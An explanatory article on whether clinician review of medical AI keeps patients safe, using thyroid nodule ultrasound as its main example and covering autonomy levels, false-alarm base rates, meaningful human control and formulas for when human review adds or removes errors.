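# Human Control of Medical AI: Testing Whether Clinician Oversight Keeps Patients Safe

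## What AI and clinicians each do in a care pathway

Medical AI is software that turns patient data, such as a scan or a log of blood-pressure readings, into an output used in care, like a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a draft prescription. US regulators have authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Usually there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it affects a patient. People who build or buy the software often cite that review as the reason to think it is safe.

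Whether a clinician's review of AI output can be trusted to keep patients safe depends on the care pathway around it. A care pathway is the sequence of steps, people and tools through which a patient moves from first contact to treatment and follow-up. The clinician's review is one step in that sequence and, like a blood test or a scan, has an error rate that researchers can measure.

### One patient with a thyroid nodule

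Thyroid nodules are lumps in the thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck. Ultrasound can find them in up to 68% of people, according to *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a consensus statement by British specialists (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026). Fewer than 10% of nodules are malignant, and most of those are small, slow-growing cancers that rarely shorten a life. The care pathway has to find the few dangerous nodules without putting everyone else through a needle biopsy or an operation.

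For example, a doctor feels a lump in a woman's neck. Ultrasound shows a dark nodule, 12 mm long, with irregular margins and small bright spots, the same findings as in a published teaching report, *Educational Case*.

Her doctor should first order a blood test of thyroid function. The first possible error is skipping this test, which can lead to needless surgery because an overactive nodule is rarely malignant but its cells often look ambiguous under the microscope. The specialist who receives the scan request can catch the omission because the request form should include the test result.

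The operator then scans the patient, choosing the angle of the probe and which images to keep. A poor choice affects every later step. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 operators, from medical students to experienced physicians, scanned the same five patients on the same ultrasound systems. The accuracy of the built-in AI ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operator can scan again if an image is bad, but a colleague who later works from the stored images cannot recover anything the operator did not record.

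The software then converts the images into a risk of malignancy. *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2026) studied a product that displays this risk as a probability, in red for higher risk and green for lower. The product analysed each nodule in two planes, and the two results conflicted in 55 of 389 nodules. It correctly classified 57% of benign nodules as benign when the results conflicted, compared with 87% when they agreed. A clinician who can see both results therefore has some warning when the score is less reliable.

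The clinician also grades the nodule on a five-step scale from benign to highly suspicious, and the grade and size together determine whether a biopsy follows. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* (Kotan and Evren, 2026) applied the American rules, which recommend a biopsy at 25 mm or more for a mildly suspicious nodule, 15 mm or more for a moderately suspicious one and 10 mm or more for a highly suspicious one. The woman's nodule is 12 mm, so she gets a biopsy if her clinician chooses the top grade but not if the clinician chooses the grade below. When choosing the grade, the clinician can correct a wrong AI score, but can also follow a wrong score or dismiss a right one.

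If she has the biopsy, a doctor draws cells through a fine needle and a pathologist grades them. The biopsy identifies most of the scan's false alarms, but it can also miss cancers. Moorthy and colleagues give false-negative rates of up to 5% when the cells look benign and 31% in one of the indeterminate categories. They want a team of surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and others to discuss every case in which the scan and biopsy results conflict, which gives several people a chance to catch an earlier mistake. *The role of artificial intelligence in thyroid cytology of indeterminate nodules* describes how AI can also be used at these later steps, in reading the cells and in choosing between surveillance and surgery.

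Later checks are more likely to catch a false alarm than a missed cancer. If a benign nodule is wrongly graded as suspicious, a pathologist still has to check it, and a team may discuss it, before a surgeon removes anything. A cancer wrongly graded as benign may get no further check, because the British statement allows clinicians to discharge patients with benign-looking nodules and no troublesome symptoms. After that, it is mostly up to the patient to notice that the lump has grown.

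### Levels of AI authority

The software in this example only offers a score, but other systems prepare prescriptions or change a dose. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts the authority given to these systems into five levels. The examples below adapt the blood-pressure illustrations in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a workshop report from PHTI, a US institute that evaluates health technology.

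| Level | What the software may do | Example in blood-pressure care |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Present information | Displays the patient's readings over time |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend a course of action | Suggests a higher dose; the clinician writes any prescription |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that waits for a person's approval | Drafts the prescription, which goes out once the clinician approves it |
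| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits, without approval of each case | Tells the patient to change the dose under an approved algorithm; a clinician steps in if readings cross a safety threshold |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt as it goes | Starts and adjusts prescriptions independently as the patient's condition changes |

Liu and Liu assign a level to each task and action in a particular workflow, so the same product can be at A1 for one task and A3 for another. At A2, the software begins to produce something executable, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation in each case before it is released. At A3, this case-by-case authorisation is no longer required. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, makes the same distinction in practical terms: drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve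 involves a different degree of agency from placing them.

A human can therefore stay in the loop up to A2. From A3 on, the clinician instead sets limits and handles exceptions. Most commercial blood-pressure tools still leave the decision or the approval to a clinician. In February 2026, PHTI described full autonomy as hypothetical, with no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) operating without oversight. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA has suggested a framework based on the software's level of activity and the severity of the consequences.

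### Why most alarms can be false

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Prevalence is the share of the tested group who have the disease, and a false alarm is a positive result in someone without it.

In Ding and colleagues' study, the thyroid software had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 84.7%. It flagged 221 nodules, and 196 of them were cancers. But 58% of the study's nodules were malignant, because the researchers included only nodules with a confirmed diagnosis. In ordinary practice, about 90–95% of thyroid nodules are benign, according to *Nationwide web survey on implementing the 2023 ETA guidelines*. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 nodules at the study's prevalence of 58%, at 5%, and at 0.5%, which represents a much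 rarer disease.

| Prevalence | Cancers | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 581 | 504 | 64 | 11% |
| 5% | 50 | 43 | 146 | 77% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 153 | 97% |

The software is identical in every row. What grows is the number of healthy people on whom it can be wrong: 15% of 950 benign nodules is a much larger number than 87% of 50 cancers. In general,

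share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

This software raises more false alarms than true ones when prevalence is below about 15%. Clinicians can also raise more false alarms than true ones. In *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, 68.5% of the 4,572 nodules that radiologists had judged suspicious enough to biopsy were benign.

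The table also makes the software look slightly better than it is, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, though both can change with the patients or scanners. In *Artificial intelligence-based multimodal multitask analysis of thyroid ultrasound image features*, another thyroid system had a sensitivity of 98.7% in the developers' internal validation and between 85.6% and 91.2% in three outside groups of patients.

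That gap is one reason for separating efficacy from effectiveness. Efficacy is how well something works under study conditions, and effectiveness is how well it works in routine care, with the staff and equipment a clinic has. Ding and colleagues measured efficacy, because one physician with more than ten years' experience performed every scan to a fixed protocol and an engineer supervised the software. Safety concerns whether the harm patients suffer from the whole arrangement, including missed cancers and needless biopsies, stays within acceptable limits.

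### Clinician alone, AI alone, and both together

To learn what the clinician and the AI each contribute, researchers need results for the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the two working as a team, judged by the team's final decision. Comparing the team with the clinician alone shows whether adding the AI helped, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the clinician's review helped. Anyone who claims that an AI is safe because a clinician checks it needs the second comparison.

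Studies that compare clinicians with and without AI often don't report how the AI performs by itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnosis. Of those 88, 67 made this comparison, and only 36 of the 67 also reported the AI's results alone.

Ding and colleagues did report all of it. Three senior and three junior sonographers (specialists in ultrasound) graded stored scans, each group by consensus, first without the AI result. The researchers then tried two ways of combining the grades with the software. In one, the group looked at the AI result and was free to revise its grade or leave it. In the other, a rule moved the grade one step towards the AI result whatever the group thought. Converted from percentages into nodules, the results were these:

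| Arrangement | Cancers missed (of 226) | False alarms (of 163 benign) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 30 | 25 | 85.9% |
| Juniors alone | 48 | 28 | 80.5% |
| Juniors, free to revise | 42 | 17 | 84.8% |
| Juniors, fixed rule | 19 | 21 | 89.7% |
| Seniors alone | 31 | 15 | 88.2% |
| Seniors, free to revise | 16 | 8 | 93.8% |
| Seniors, fixed rule | 25 | 15 | 89.7% |

The seniors did best when they could use their judgement, beating both the software and their own first reading. When the juniors were free to revise, they improved slightly on their own first reading, though not by a statistically significant margin, and missed 12 more cancers than the software did alone. A hospital that compared only juniors with and without AI would see a modest gain, but would not see that their review had let through cancers the software alone would have flagged. The fixed rule prevented most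 of these extra misses, but did so by giving the juniors no say once the AI result was in.

Two groups of three people agreed on these grades using stored scans from one hospital, so the exact effect sizes should not carry much weight. Edström and colleagues, whose operators did their own scanning, found no gain. The operators' biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI result and 69.2% afterwards, while the AI alone averaged 71.3%.

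Although the average did not change, operators changed their recommendation 11 times, according to *The human variable* (Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the trial. Four changes caught a cancer that the operator would have missed, four abandoned a cancer that the operator had found, and three sent a benign nodule for biopsy. Only one of the five nodules was malignant, so all eight changes involving cancer concern the same nodule. Athreya and colleagues call the trial inconclusive, which seems right, but it still illustrates how an unchanged average can hide similar numbers of corrections and new errors.

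### Why an accurate AI does not make a safe pathway

A more accurate grade helps a patient only if it changes her care, and the rest of the pathway may prevent that. When free to revise, the senior clinicians in Ding and colleagues' study correctly classified 15 more cancers than before, but the number of cancers that qualified for biopsy rose only from 86 to 87. The biopsy rules exclude many small nodules however suspicious they look, and about half the cancers in the study measured less than 9 mm. The practical gain, which the rise in sensitivity does not show, was that the number of benign nodules due for biopsy fell from 50 to 11.

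A reduction in biopsies also has to be shown to be safe before it counts as a safety gain. Kotan and Evren had ChatGPT grade 1,009 nodules from patients who were already having biopsies. Under the size rules for biopsy, the AI's grades would have led to 469 biopsies and the radiologists' grades to 993. The AI assigned a high-risk category to every cancer later confirmed by surgery, which is encouraging, but only 73 of the nodules went to surgery. An investigator also picked the clearest image of each nodule by hand. Kotan and Evren say their findings do not show that clinicians can safely skip biopsies. No radiologist saw the AI's grades, so the study did not test how well radiologists and the AI work together, or what a radiologist would do when the software called a suspicious-looking nodule harmless. That would depend partly on whether the radiologist had the time, knowledge and authority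 to disagree.

Participants in the PHTI workshop concluded that evidence should cover the full workflow, including human oversight, and show whether it improves outcomes. Such studies are still scarce. Strong and colleagues found 26 studies of treatment decisions, four of which measured what happened to patients.

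## What makes human control of medical AI meaningful

Human control of medical AI is meaningful when the responsible person has the knowledge, time, authority and practical ability to change what the system does. A radiologist can approve every AI result and still have little control if she doesn't know when the software tends to fail, has only thirty seconds per scan, or opens the case after the biopsy request has gone out.

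The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control of such weapons, but they had no detailed account of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) provided a philosophical account that writers on medical AI have since borrowed.

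A person can be in the loop without being in control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the outcome, but has no information for deciding when not to press it. Another operator may have the information but misjudge what the machine can do. Blaming either of them for a bad outcome could be unfair, and hard to defend in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently.

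### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. Under the one they call tracking, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. For thyroid software, tracking the facts would mean that:

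- if the nodule were malignant, the software would flag it;
- if the nodule were benign, the software would not flag it.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, including untested ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Thyroid software could go wrong in the same way if most of the cancer images in its training data came from one hospital's scanner. The condition allows for some errors, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

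A system can get the facts right and still fail to track the reasons. Software that detected every 5 mm thyroid cancer and ordered a biopsy for each would not respond to the reason for size rules, which is to spare people a procedure for small cancers that would probably never harm them. It would also fail to respond to the wishes of a frail patient who would refuse surgery whatever the biopsy showed.

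The definition does not specify whose reasons count, so people can agree on it and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. It also allows a person to have meaningful control while pursuing bad aims. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is to blame because of that control.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Similarly, people hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash, even though the driver couldn't steer properly at the time, because the driver decided to drink before driving. With medical software, responsibility might trace back to the manager who bought it or the engineer who designed it.

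The same person must have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. A thyroid clinic could have the same gap. In the study by Ding and colleagues, the software was much less reliable on benign nodules when its readings from two planes conflicted. If the developer knows this but leaves clinicians to allow for it, and the clinicians don't know about it, nobody both understands the weakness and takes responsibility for it.

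Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can exercise control earlier, by deciding where and when a system may run, though they doubt that existing military procedures are enough. People can also simplify the system's surroundings, such as by giving self-driving cars lanes without cyclists. A hospital could restrict an AI to the kinds of patients and scanners on which it has proved reliable. By this standard, software that changes doses within set limits (level A3 in Liu and Liu's scheme) could be under meaningful human control, and software whose every output a clinician approves could lack it.

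### Applying the idea to clinical software

Medical writing adopted the term "meaningful human control" faster than the theory behind it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched the literature up to September 2021 and found 42 health-related texts that used the term. Of these, 28 discussed it in only one or two paragraphs, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. When the texts specified who should be in control, they usually named clinicians (25 mentions) rather than patients (five) or designers (four).

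Hille and colleagues concluded that medicine had no robust concept of meaningful human control. They suggest asking who makes control possible, who exercises it and who checks whether it worked. The texts they reviewed contained especially little about checking, and the evaluator mentioned most often, government, came up only twice. The review also warns of a "labelling gap", in which people treat the label of meaningful control as a justification for using a system, even though a hospital can have full control of a tool that it should not be using.

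Some researchers have applied the two conditions to clinical decision support, meaning software that advises on diagnosis or treatment. According to *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to such software, tracking would require the software to adjust to moral or factual input, and someone would have to decide which values it follows. The study's full title includes the complaint that the AI "only shows me one road". A tool that displays a single recommendation gives a clinician no way to enter a patient's preference to avoid surgery.

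In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) place control more firmly with the clinician. They start from an older view of medicine as a moral commitment to a particular patient and derive five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, the AI's contribution is traceable and explainable, patients know about that contribution, and clinicians keep the authority to decide.

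A clinician can have authority over a medical AI system on paper but be unable to exercise it. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) compare two clinicians whose hospitals have the same validated software. One has the training, support and information needed to evaluate its outputs, while the other only has access to it. Tambone and colleagues think it may be reasonable to demand less of the second clinician, because a duty to supervise means little when a clinician lacks what is needed to carry it out.

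### Four conditions and how to observe them

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four such conditions in a 2026 commentary. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them as knowledge of how the system works, time to judge its output, authority to disagree with it and a practical way to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, calls them epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. Knowledge is also part of tracing. The other three help determine whether a clinician's reasons can change what happens to the patient, as tracking requires.

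A hospital can look for evidence of each condition. The signs below are illustrations for thyroid software, not an established checklist.

| Condition | Sign that it is met | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Clinicians can say for which nodules and images the software is unreliable | Clinicians treat a score the same way whether or not the two planes agree |
| Time | Reviews take longer when the case is difficult or the clinician disagrees with the software | Clinicians approve most results within seconds, including the difficult ones |
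| Authority | Junior staff reject results and record why, without a senior's permission | Rejecting a result needs a supervisor's approval, while accepting it takes one click |
| Ability to intervene | A changed grade also changes the report and cancels the biopsy request | The request has already gone out, or the rejected score still triggers a referral |

Much of this evidence comes from ordinary work. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides, acceptances and later actions as data that a hospital can collect when staff review AI outputs. The hospital also has to decide in advance how review should work, and *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends specifying who reviews an output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse a decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds a useful test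 of the ability to intervene, which is whether the clinician can carry on safely when the system is unavailable.

None of these signs is conclusive. If clinicians reject only 1% of results, the software may be excellent or the clinicians may be approving results without checking them. To tell the difference, the hospital needs to know which results were wrong. The conditions also make a good check possible but don't guarantee one. The junior sonographers in Ding and colleagues' study were free to change their grades after seeing the AI result, and they still missed 12 more cancers than the software did alone.

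### When the clinician and the AI disagree about a nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a benign cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, then reassure the patient. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient suffers from a delayed diagnosis and the endocrinologist may be liable.

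An endocrinologist's knowledge determines how much weight she gives the software's warning. In a clinic where 5% of nodules are malignant, about three-quarters of the warnings from software like Ding and colleagues' would be false. If she knows this, and knows whether the software often mistakes cysts for cancers, she has grounds to trust her own reading instead of having to guess from a red warning alone. With enough time, she can scan the nodule again from another angle or compare it with an earlier image, which may settle the question without a biopsy.

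A clinician reviewing an AI's flag has the formal authority to reject it, but rejecting it takes more work and carries more personal risk than accepting it. A hospital could reduce that imbalance by asking her for a short reason whichever way she decides. It could also give her options between accepting and rejecting, such as getting a colleague's opinion or ordering a repeat scan in a few months. Her decision must also take effect, so if the flag has already put the patient on a biopsy list, somebody must be able to take the patient off it.

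Disagreement is more dangerous when the clinician finds a nodule suspicious and the AI classifies it as harmless than when the reverse happens, because a missed cancer may get no further check. If a clinic makes overriding the AI equally laborious in both cases, it will discourage some biopsies that would have found a cancer.

Even very accurate software would not make these decisions easy. Omeljančiuk and colleagues draw on work by the philosophers Kempt and Nagel, who treat the AI as a second opinion. When a second opinion conflicts with the first, the clinician has more to consider.

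### Control over one case and control over the system

The endocrinologist controls what happens to one patient, while other people decide whether to buy the software, where to set the threshold for flagging a nodule, and when to install updates or switch the software off. Liu and Liu propose case-by-case authorisation as well as controls over the software itself, which would withhold, downgrade or suspend its permitted actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold.

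A clinician and a hospital can each catch failures that the other is likely to miss:

| Failure | Clinician reviewing one patient | Hospital controlling the system |
|---|---|---|
| The software misreads a poor image | Can scan again | Notices only if it keeps happening |
| The result is accurate but the usual next step does not suit the patient | Can find out by talking to the patient | Rarely has the information |
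| An update raises the rate of false alarms | Sees too few cases to be sure | Can compare rates and restore the old version |
| The software misses more cancers in one group of patients | Sees too few cases, and may never hear of a missed cancer | Can compare groups if it records outcomes |
| The threshold produces more biopsies than the clinic can handle | Can only turn down referrals one by one | Can change the threshold or add capacity |

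A rough calculation shows that a clinician working alone sees too few cases to detect a bad update. Suppose the update raises the share of benign nodules that the software flags from 15% to 25%. A clinician who sees 20 benign nodules a month can expect three false alarms before the update and five after it. But even without the update, chance would produce five or more in about one month in six. A group of hospitals that sees 2,000 benign nodules would go from about 300 false alarms to about 500, which chance could not plausibly explain.

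*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* concludes that endoscopists can't inspect the training data, alter updates or detect drift (a change over time in patients, data or practice) by themselves, so it divides the work. Developers define the intended use, document the limits and validate updates. Hospitals handle purchasing, local testing, training, monitoring and incidents. Clinicians interpret the output for the patient in front of them.

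Medical AI can cause problems without any individual error. *From model failure to system harm* describes a threshold that finds more cases but sends more patients to specialists than they can see, so everyone waits longer. It recommends agreeing on responses beforehand, such as changing the threshold, narrowing the group of patients or returning to the previous arrangement. Someone must also be able to carry out these responses. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that oversight staff need both the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system.

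### The case against relying on the clinician

Toro-Tobon and colleagues think putting a clinician in the loop mostly moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. US, European and World Health Organization recommendations all call for clinicians to review AI outputs. This makes clinicians, who are already short of time and attention, the people finally responsible for the safety of systems they didn't build and often can't inspect. Some of these systems, such as general-purpose chatbots in primary care, also often escape regulation, so the clinician's review may be the main safeguard.

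The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians. Software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation illustrates the problem with relying on them. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out that clinicians must answer for text they did not fully write and spot omissions that the text may not reveal.

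In a *Lancet* viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises in *Who's really in the loop?*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human review "symbolic reassurance" and give three reasons why it fails. AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale. A single reviewer, whom the rules assume to be neutral, may not notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. And clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the output. Abulibdeh and colleagues also consider constant human availability unrealistic and a possible source of risk in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads.

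One set of proposals would treat AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The power to suspend a system addresses unequal harm most directly. Software might perform acceptably on average for women and for older patients, yet miss many cancers in older women from one minority. Even a careful clinician could not see that pattern by reviewing one scan at a time.

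Both articles present arguments rather than experiments, and neither shows that a clinician's review is useless. Their criticism applies most strongly to hospitals and regulators that treat the review as the only safeguard, and less to hospitals that also monitor the system and give clinicians enough time for the review. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a World Endoscopy Organization survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary.

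### Accountability and accuracy

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend the clinician's role without claiming that clinicians make fewer mistakes than AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, often with no single correct answer. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may differ from the patient in health, circumstances or goals. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from a guideline, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

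Tambone and colleagues describe a case in which an AI predicts that a medicine taken by a child with heart disease may cause a harmful reaction, and suggests changing it. If an equally good alternative exists, the change makes sense. If the medicine is keeping the child stable and the alternatives are risky, it may be better to continue it and watch the child closely. The prediction can be equally accurate in both situations. The right choice also depends on the family's concerns and on whether the hospital can monitor the child.

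The American Medical Association takes a similar position in a 2026 framework released with the Digital Medicine Society. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reports that the framework treats human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of technology as lasting responsibilities of physicians, even as individual tasks change. Owens contrasts the framework with a *JAMA* opinion piece by former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and others. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatments and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse.

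The two sides are partly answering different questions. Emanuel and his co-authors make a claim about accuracy, which researchers can test task by task, and the clinician may do worse than the AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, though such tests cover only part of clinical practice. Parsons and Rodman make a claim about accountability, which better software would not refute. But accountability does not ensure safety either, because a doctor can be fully answerable for a decision that her review made worse.

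Parsons and Rodman suggest that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is plausible, but weighing them differently doesn't always lead to a better decision. An endocrinologist who fears blame for a missed cancer, for example, has a personal reason to order a biopsy that her patient doesn't need.

Parsons and Rodman also hold that a clinician is meaningfully accountable for a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a doctor who approves hundreds of results at a few seconds each is not meaningfully accountable, even if she is legally responsible. This view is closer to that of Toro-Tobon and colleagues than Parsons and Rodman's conclusions suggest.

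A hospital can check accountability separately from accuracy. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* suggests that after an important AI-assisted decision, patients should be able to find out who is accountable for it, ask a person to reconsider it, learn the reasons for the result, and obtain a correction or remedy if it caused avoidable harm.

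## When a clinician's check lowers the error rate and when it raises it

A clinician who reviews an AI's outputs can correct its mistakes, but she can also replace correct outputs with wrong decisions. Whether her review lowers the error rate depends on how often she does each and how often the AI is wrong.

### The error-rate formula

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let *c* be the error detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the clinician notices and corrects. Let *h* be the harmful override rate, the share of correct AI outputs that the clinician changes into a wrong decision.

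After her review, the wrong outputs she failed to correct make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the correct outputs she spoiled make up (1 − e)h. Therefore:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

Without the review, the error rate would be e. The review lowers it only if the cases she rescues outnumber the cases she spoils:

e·c > (1 − e)·h

Suppose she corrects half of the wrong outputs (c = 50%) and spoils one correct output in 50 (h = 2%). For every 1,000 cases, the results depend on the AI as follows:

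| AI error rate | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 19.6 | 2.96% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 2.05% |

The clinician performs equally well in every row. She removes about a third of the weakest AI's errors, but when the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, she increases the number of errors by about half. Her check leaves the error rate unchanged when e = h ÷ (c + h), which here is about 3.8%.

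The review works like a test for AI errors, with sensitivity c, specificity 1 − h and prevalence e. When AI errors are rare, most of its alarms can be false, as with a test for a rare disease. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, about 74% of the changes that affect whether the answer is right are corrections, compared with only 34% if it is wrong in 2%. A hospital can audit a sample of overrides to see which way they go. If more of them turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse, the review is adding errors.

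The audit has to go case by case, because the same total can result from different mixes of corrected and new errors. In the thyroid study by Ding and colleagues, the software alone made 55 errors, and the junior sonographers who were free to revise their grades made 59. The juniors might have corrected none of the software's errors and made four correct results wrong, or corrected 30 and made 34 wrong. A hospital would need different training for each problem. The seniors finished with 24 errors, so they must have corrected at least 31 of the software's 55, an error detection rate of at least 56%.

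### Counting harm instead of errors

A missed cancer and a needless biopsy are both errors, but they are rarely equally bad, so a clinician's review can raise the number of errors and still reduce harm.

For example, suppose an AI assesses 1,000 nodules and gets 20 wrong, missing 10 cancers and raising 10 false alarms. The clinician corrects half of each type of error, but she also overrides about 20 correct outputs, each time sending a benign nodule for biopsy as a precaution. The hospital counts a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a needless biopsy.

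| Arrangement | Missed cancers | Needless biopsies | Total errors | Harm, in needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| Cautious review | 5 | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| Review that also dismisses four cancers the AI found | 9 | 21 | 30 | 111 |

The cautious review raises the number of errors by half but cuts the harm by about a third. That reduction in harm disappears if, in four of the 20 cases where the review replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one, the AI had found a cancer.

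More generally, the review reduces harm if e·c times the average harm of the errors it removes is greater than (1 − e)·h times the average harm of the errors it adds. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and c and h are the same as before, the removed errors have to be about twice as harmful, on average, as the added ones.

The result also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. In this example, the cautious review is better only if a missed cancer counts for more than three needless biopsies. That seems easy to accept for a fast-growing tumour, but less obvious for a small thyroid cancer that would never have troubled the patient. The hospital has to choose the weights, preferably before it sees the results.

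### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats c as a single number, but c depends on how often the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them, working alone, is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong in about 10 cases, so the clinician's own reading would be right in about 90 of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. If blurred images lead both of them to the wrong answer in 60 cases, her own reading could correct at most 40 of the AI's errors. A clinician's 90% accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how many AI errors she will catch.

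A clinician and an AI model can also make the same error because they rely on the same medical record. A reader's comment under a post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad describes a record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. The comment also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers put one false detail into clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50–82% of their outputs. A clinician who checks the output against the same record has no better information than the model, unless she asks the patient.

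A clinician can learn things from talking to the patient that the AI doesn't know. In The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), the physician Lee Schwamm says doctors learn to read subtle signs that almost nobody writes down, while a chatbot has only the data it receives. The endocrinologist from the earlier example might learn that her patient had radiation treatment to the neck as a child, which the scan request did not mention. A study based on written cases gives the clinician and the AI the same facts, so it may understate c in a real clinic.

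The values of c and h also change when the AI improves. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised this problem with the physician and author Robert Wachter. If the AI was right the last 20 times, the clinician has learned to trust it by the time it goes wrong. Even trained clinicians can be poor at detecting the AI's errors. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose AI gave some deliberately flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received accurate suggestions.

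Greater trust would also make the clinician less likely to override correct outputs. Suppose that, as the AI's error rate falls to 2%, her detection rate, c, drops from 50% to 20%. If h stays at 2%, the final error rate is 3.56%, much worse than the AI alone. If h falls to 0.2%, the final error rate is 1.8%, slightly better than the AI alone. If c is unchanged, a tenfold fall in the AI's error rate means that the highest h at which review still helps also falls about tenfold. Anyone who predicts that better AI will make review harmful is assuming that h won't fall fast enough.

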